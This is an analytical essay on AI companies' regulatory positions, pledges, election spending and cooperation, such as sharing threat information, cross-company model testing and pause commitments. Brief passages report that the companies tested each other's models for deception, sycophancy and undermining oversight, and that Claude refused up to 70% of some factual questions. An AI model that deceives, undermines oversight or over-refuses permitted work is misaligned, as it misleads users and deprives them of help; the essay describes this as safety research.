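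Less than four weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, showed that this was not quite true. In an essay summarised in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he argued that the main danger was one government or company having too much power over AI. He opposed any policy that would slow American releases "even by a month", because foreign models could race ahead. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

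OpenAI moved the other way, toward regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in September to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent risk assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in model capabilities. Another reason may have been that the federal government had already restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without any published standard, and a company in that position gives up less by accepting written rules.

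### What each company asks for

The table condenses the positions on five issues. Where Microsoft has said nothing more recent, it gives the 2023 position.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with outside evaluators | Mandatory, by a federal centre | Developer attests that it tested properly | Yes, under clear rules | No; offers access during training |
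| Power to block a release | Yes, with legal limits | Not proposed | No discretionary government power | Licence (2023) | Opposes any delay |
| Outside audits | Required, with published reviews | Required | Annual, with confidential reports | Part of licensing (2023) | Not mentioned |
| Preemption of state law | Only by a strong federal law | State laws as a bridge to a federal one | Federal lead on national security | No clear position | No clear position |
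| July 2026 open-weight letter | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed and published it | Signed |

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has the most detailed proposal on testing. It would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The requirement would apply above the EU's computing threshold of 10^25 operations, and only to developers with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The spending criterion would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing.

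OpenAI wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal office, to evaluate the most capable models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes instead that the developer of each major new model attest to an industry-funded body that it followed its published framework and tested the model to appropriate standards. Google would also give the government early access to models with advanced abilities in sensitive areas.

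Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed in July that frontier models need an assessment before release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. Meta rejects a pre-release review, but Zuckerberg proposes that companies lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials might then learn of a danger earlier than from a final test. But they would be looking at an unfinished model, and the company would still choose the release date.

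The companies disagree most over an agency's power to block models. Anthropic would let an agency act if a developer skipped the required tests, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the problem was fixed and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic listed several ways to limit this power, such as making the agency go to court first. It also wanted a rule against disadvantaging any developer on grounds unrelated to its models' test results and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published this proposal shortly before the Commerce Department issued an order against its models.

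None of the others went this far in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June blueprint cannot block a release. In his September post, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them. Google's plan relies on certification. Microsoft wanted more in 2023, when Smith called for a new agency and for licences before release, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* In 2026 he asked for clear rules and light but sufficient regulation.

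Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support outside audits, but they mean different things by the word. Anthropic's evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review saying where it disagreed. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Google's auditors would work from a predefined set of documents and, at first, check only whether a company had followed its own framework. The company could respond to the findings before the report was final, and the report would be confidential. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as "voluntary".

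The same gap appeared in Massachusetts, where OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of one bill. Anthropic's version required independent testing every six months and public reports of the results, and it let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI's version had none of these provisions. By September, OpenAI also supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation.

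Anthropic wants Congress to preempt state AI laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it wants federal law to override only the state rules that it directly replaces. OpenAI is more willing to compromise. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks states should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, and he called the House's June draft on preemption "a productive step forward". Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws. Google thinks the federal government should lead on national security but takes no explicit position on preemption.

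When Smith complained in an interview about "regulation without transparent or complete rules," he was talking about the federal government's restrictions on individual models. Pielemeier and colleagues read the remark as criticism of the current patchwork, but it is weak evidence of what Microsoft thinks of state laws.

Most of these companies would probably accept one national law in place of many state ones if they could choose its terms. The argument over preemption is therefore largely about bargaining power. A company that wants a strong federal law but expects a weak one has reason to oppose preemption until Congress offers a stronger bill.

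### The open-weight dispute

Open-weight models divided the companies differently, and the division changed within days. OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to agree on 22 July 2026, when Axios reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI's position was already mixed. It had its own open model, and a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Its main complaint was about distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

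The immediate cause of the dispute was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. The signatories acknowledged that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but they asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They argued that open models help defenders find weaknesses and keep AI from concentrating in a few hands.

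Meta and Microsoft signed the open letter early. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by the start of August. Amazon and Musk's SpaceX also signed.

OpenAI had warned against distillation before it signed a letter defending it. The letter calls distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, but makes an exception for "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models. That exception is broad enough for a company to sign the letter and still object when a Chinese rival distils its models.

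Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. He wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

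He disagreed with the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted such questions settled by tests rather than assumptions.

However, the same tests would affect open and closed models differently. Only the developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and block dangerous requests. If the tests measure the danger that remains after safeguards, as Anthropic's framework does, an open model will fail where an equally capable closed one passes. Anthropic's proposal could therefore work much like a ban on the most capable open models, though the company isn't asking for one. Amodei did mention research on making open models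 safer, which could narrow the difference.

Lehane seemed to have this in mind when he wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Yet OpenAI also wants mandatory rules based on what a model can do, and it expects open models to approach the current frontier. Unless Congress exempted open models, any that reached the frontier would face those rules too, so the two companies' proposals differed less than their signatures did.

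### How far business models predict positions

Forlini (2026) argued in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. This explains fairly well why the letter's main supporters backed it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power, which their customers need whichever model they run. Meta can afford to give models away because it earns money from advertising. In August it announced that it would publish the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and of a version of its main model, Muse Spark 1.2.

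Anthropic's position also fits its business interests, because free models threaten its main business. But OpenAI signed, even though it is in much the same business. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may have feared a government that dictates which models companies can offer, because it had just needed to work closely with officials on GPT-5.6. If so, its experience with the government influenced its decision more than its business model did.

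Business models are worse at predicting companies' positions on a legal power to block model releases. Meta is among the most opposed and Anthropic among the least, although a delay would cost Anthropic more than any other company and Meta less than most. How a company releases its models is a better predictor, since tests before release matter most to a developer that cannot correct a model afterwards. This fits Meta's objections but doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI differ.

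Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree about the danger. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of both companies' public statements that year. About 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. However, what the companies talk about may not reflect what they believe. Anthropic may also expect to pass strict tests more easily than its rivals, in which case strict rules would help its business. Both explanations could be true, and public documents are not enough to separate them.

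### When the government moves against one company

Hundreds of companies signed a letter when a ban threatened models that many of them used or sold. Anthropic found less support in February 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted it alone after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute continued into late July, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, claimed that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter".

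The reaction to the Commerce Department's order in June shows that a company can support government action against a competitor. Smith said the government had been right to act on what it believed was an urgent security risk. By his account, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said he felt "good" about the decision to block foreign access.

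Smith did agree with part of Anthropic's complaint. He said that the government lacked proper tools for regulating frontier AI and that businesses could not plan without rules. So Microsoft defended a principle that would protect every developer, including itself, but did not defend Anthropic. The theory of free riding would predict this, because clear procedures would benefit the whole industry, while a company that defends a rival risks its own standing with officials. Smith may also simply have thought the government was right about Fable.

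A joint letter lowers the risk of retaliation, because officials cannot easily punish 235 companies for signing it. That may be part of why Google and OpenAI signed only after dozens of others had.

### Election money

Political spending is better evidence of commitment than signing a letter, which costs almost nothing. Much of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which supports faster development and lighter regulation. The main group on the other side is Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and works with three super PACs.

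Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported from the group's filing. By the end of March 2026 the total was $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. These four people supplied about 99% of the total. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

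In the second quarter, Leading the Future sent $10 million to each of two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and still had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, put the network's spending for or against candidates at $37.6 million over 243 purchases.

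Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026. One of the group's super PACs raised another $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by the end of March the group's committee for Democrats had spent roughly $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee, a member of Congress from North Carolina. The committee had also spent nearly $470,000 on Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

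In November, the industry's biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported combined results for the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Their committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats that their candidates would have won without the money.

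None of this shows that voters rejected light regulation of AI. Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on the House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so the $37.6 million from Leading the Future's network was about 1% of that total. Voters had many other reasons to choose one candidate over another. Public First also had an interest in describing the result as a rejection of its opponents.

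### Who pays for common positions

The donor lists fit Olson's theory in one respect: a few donors with large stakes gave most of the money on each side. Andreessen and Horowitz may have been willing to pay so much because they are investors, and a firm with shares in many AI companies gains more from a friendlier law than any one of those companies would. Perplexity's $100,000 is closer to what Olson expected from a small member that can rely on the large ones.

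But free riding does not explain why there are two networks. They want different laws, and a company is not free riding when it declines to fund a campaign it opposes. OpenAI's president and Anthropic gave money to opposing sides, even though both companies say they want mandatory federal rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that Leading the Future campaigns against state AI rules while OpenAI endorses state bills. Brockman's donations are his own, so they are not strictly evidence of what OpenAI wants, but they make it harder for legislators to know how much weight to give the company's endorsements.

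Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Forlini. That is slightly more than he and his wife had given to Leading the Future by the end of March. Whatever his motive, such a gift can buy goodwill for one donor or company, and Olson expected companies to pay readily for private benefits of this sort.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come closest to agreeing on outside testing, which all three say they support in some form. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI and Google have contributed plans and endorsements, and neither appears among the main disclosed donors to the two election networks. If Congress passes a testing law, OpenAI and Google will get the single national standard they have asked for, and Anthropic may have paid for much of the campaign. Anthropic's spending would also serve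 its own aims, since it supports the version with a power to block releases, which the other two have not asked for.

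## Pledges and shared threat information

All six frontier developers have signed safety pledges since 2023. Signing costs far less than an election campaign, but a pledge could still change what developers do. In the version of the testing game where an accident hurts everyone, a company tests its model if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. A public promise from the rival might convince the company that the likelihood is that high.

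A promise to run safety tests is more persuasive when companies that plan to skip them are less likely to make it. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 40% likely to test, and that any rival planning to test would sign a pledge to do so. If a rival planning to skip the tests would sign too, the signature leaves the estimate at 40%, and the company skips its own tests. But if the consequences of breaking the pledge are serious enough that only a quarter of such rivals would sign, the signature raises the estimate to about 73% (0.4 divided by 0.4 + 0.15), and the company tests. A pledge that anyone can comfortably sign therefore does little to coordinate companies, even if every signer is sincere.

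A company that breaks a pledge usually faces bad publicity, and perhaps worse relations with officials. These consequences work like the small fine in the testing game, but only if somebody notices the breach. If outsiders notice one breach in four, a loss of 2 deters no more than a certain loss of 0.5. The wording of a pledge therefore matters a good deal. Anyone can check whether a company published a document by a given date, but it is much harder to tell whether the company "empowered" its safety team.

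### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outside testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society and apply AI to major social problems.

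The July text covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without the pledge applying. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signer's own best model. It set up no way to check whether signers complied.

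At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments asked companies for a pledge that would be easier to check. Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined when a risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. No other pledge discussed here is as demanding, although each company sets its own level.

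The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much closer to law. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies have to show this in some other way.

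Olson thought large groups needed this kind of separate reward, and it probably helps explain why Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the code. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI still face the same duties and fines under the Act as the other companies.

President Trump's administration obtained its own pledge on 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not by Microsoft or Amazon. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on independent audits and internal controls.

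The accord had no dates until December. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep the most concrete promise, to hire auditors, by signing a contract. The Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent auditor from 2028 anyway, so the promise mostly brings forward a cost they already expected. It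 is still a change for Meta, which had not mentioned outside audits in its policy proposals.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA considered the call too weak.

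The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are vaguer still. They came out of a meeting between King Charles and AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. The ten principles, as summarised in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), hold that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, that caution at the frontier is common sense and that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. The summarised principles set no deadlines or numerical targets for companies.

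It is unclear which companies have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists most of the same companies, but only as contributors to the discussions. A company cannot use the principles to predict what its rivals will do, though they may influence how executives think, and Ditchley did not intend them as a system of regulation.

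| Pledge | Who drafted it | Who signed | What outsiders can check | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, 2023 | White House, in talks with the companies | 16 companies | Whatever a company chooses to publish | Reputation |
| Seoul, 2024 | British and South Korean governments, with the companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Whether a framework exists, and what is in it | Reputation |
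| EU code, 2025 | Independent experts | Most large developers; xAI in part; not Meta | Published summaries; the Commission can demand more | Fines, if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| White House accord, 2026 | White House, in talks with the companies | Six companies | Whether a company hires an auditor on time | Reputation and standing with officials |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | Ditchley Foundation | Unclear | Almost nothing | Nothing defined |

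### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

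The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Results varied even more between promises than between companies:

| Promise | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

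The best result is partly an artefact of the scoring, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points by default. The other half still averaged 84%. On weight security, eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that promise, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

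A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The study therefore measures disclosure more reliably than conduct. It also cannot measure the pledge's effect on what companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models.

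The two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. If two people reading the same documents disagree this often about whether a company kept its word, its rivals will struggle to decide when to hold it to account.

A company can get credit for an easy version of a promise to share information without doing the harder one. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum where it could share information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government office. The researchers found evidence that 56% had shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

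Twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge had published a safety framework by late 2025, some of them after the February deadline. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already used.

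These criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such a threshold, nobody outside a company can tell when its promise to stop should take effect.

It is too early to judge the EU code in the same way, because the Commission could not impose fines under the relevant part of the AI Act until August 2026.

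### The Frontier Model Forum

Wang and colleagues also found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. The members averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. One of the 30 indicators gave companies a point for membership, but that explains only about three percentage points of the gap. The members were also among the largest companies and the earliest to sign, so they probably had more safety work to report before they joined. Inflection, which signed just as early but was not a member, scored 37%.

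Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they signed the White House commitments. Confino (2023) reported that they planned a charter and an advisory board and said they would consider more members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but xAI has not joined. The membership was unchanged in mid-2026, when the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it had allocated more than $10 million in funding to others.

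The Forum had promised from the start to build a way for companies to exchange information about risks, but its members signed an agreement to do so only in March 2025, twenty months later. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting its training data.
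- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and can include details of who is behind an attack and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in developing biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Companies give up the most when they share information in the last category. Competitors learn little about a company's business from a new jailbreak, but a warning that its unreleased model has become good at hacking shows them how far its research has progressed.

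According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. The Forum said its procedures protected trade secrets and complied with competition law. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

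The update does not include the number of warnings sent, a list of contributors or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. It is good evidence that the exchange exists but weaker evidence that it works, because the Forum was reporting on itself. The members could publish totals without revealing any attack.

Sharing of this kind also leaves the public uninformed. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in May that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a mechanism combining them could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The distinction is reasonable, because engineers need technical details quickly and in confidence, while a regulator needs to know what went wrong and who was responsible. An active exchange between companies therefore can't replace the reports that the state laws and the AI Act require.

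### Why distillation brought rivals together

The most visible use of the Forum was to detect model copying. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". This means distilling a model in breach of its developer's terms of access. Developers also distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

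The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A longer version of the same story, The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), adds that OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. It also cites an anonymous source as saying that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

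Pooling evidence helps because anyone copying AI models needs a very large number of their answers and can collect them from several companies. If the copier uses similar prompts, payment details or network addresses at each company, a pattern that one company finds may help another identify the copier's accounts.

A small example shows why companies can sustain such an exchange more easily than restraint. Suppose a company that passes on a warning loses 1, in staff time and in what it reveals about its defences, while its rival gains 3. If both companies share, each gains 2. A company that only receives gains 3, and one that only gives loses 1. In a single exchange, each would do better to keep quiet, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the exchange can happen every month, and companies can cut off a rival that never contributes. A company that keeps quiet then gains an extra 1 once but misses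 out on 2 in every later month. If q is the chance that the exchange continues for another month, sharing is worth 2/(1 − q) in total, which is at least the 3 gained by keeping quiet whenever q is at least one-third.

With distillation, a company may gain from sharing even if it gets nothing in return. A cheap copy of Claude can take customers from OpenAI as well as from Anthropic. If a warning costs OpenAI 1 but saves it 1.5 by helping keep such a copy off the market, OpenAI comes out ahead whatever Anthropic does.

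When companies hold back risky models, they cannot stop a rival from benefiting from the lower risk. A company that holds back alone also loses customers.

Stopping distillation mostly hurts outsiders. The copiers lose a source of training data, and customers lose cheaper products. Part of the developers' complaint was that imitations could undercut them on price. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also raises the safety concern that a copy may reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. That concern is plausible, but the companies would have had good commercial reasons to cooperate without it. The case shows that rivals can work together against a common competitor, which is much easier than restraining themselves.

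Nor did it end the problem. OpenAI was still complaining to policymakers about distillation in July.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, false statements and deceptive behaviour.

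Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

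Unlike a pledge, such tests can give a company its own evidence about how a rival's models behave. In the assurance game, that evidence could be enough to make both companies careful. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, not the unreleased ones that matter most in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The companies kept this cooperation separate from their commercial disputes. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Claude's terms of service. But it promised to keep access open for safety tests. The arrangement depended on goodwill, since neither company had committed to regular tests.

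### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

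Both companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also promised to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks, and to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The promise about safeguards has no deadline or measure, and outsiders will find it hard to confirm that every internal system has moved on time.

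Either company could have gained attention by publishing first, but both depend on the cryptography, and an early leak would have hurt them along with everyone else. The government also acted as a go-between. The companies did not say whether they had shown each other their findings, so the statement is evidence that they coordinated disclosure, but not that they shared research.

The restraint applies to publication and access, not to the pace of development. The companies defended continued testing by arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be right, but a company could use the same argument against almost any agreement to slow down.

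### Which promises became practice

Companies have kept up the Forum's information exchange the longest, from the March 2025 agreement to at least the distillation work a year later. Publishing safety frameworks also became normal among the largest developers, and California, New York and Illinois then required it by law. A company gives up little by doing either, even if some rivals do not.

There is little public evidence that companies kept their 2023 promises to secure model weights and reward people who report flaws, although some may have done more in private. The Seoul promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous is the weakest, because most companies never specified when it would apply. It is also the only one of these promises that could make a company fall behind its competitors.

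## Promises to slow down if the others do

A company that holds back a dangerous model while its rivals carry on bears all the losses from the delay, and the public may be hardly any safer. The companies' safety frameworks therefore make some commitments depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

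These clauses are reasonable in that once one company sells a model that helps people make weapons, anyone a second company refuses can go to the first, so the second company's safeguards prevent little. But if every framework contains such a clause, one careless release lets all the other companies relax their safeguards, and the least careful developer sets the standard. The clauses may also protect a developer from California's fines, since using an exception written into its own framework is probably not a breach.

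### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

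The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited this decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories mainly objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers published the statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

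Anthropic's argument is strongest when several rivals are close behind, because one company's pause then changes little. But every frontier developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Dropping the published commitment to pause also made it harder for rivals to predict what Anthropic would do, which they need to know when deciding whether to be careful themselves.

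### The option to pause

The alternative is a conditional commitment, which binds a company only if its rivals slow down too. Anthropic moved towards this on 4 June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research organisation. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

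They argued that everyone would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. Fortune (2026) described this as a call for an industry-wide pause, which goes further than asking for the option to pause. As saanyaojha noted in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, they also made it a condition that any pause be verifiable and coordinated across companies and countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Institute would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown and organise a debate on how verification might work.

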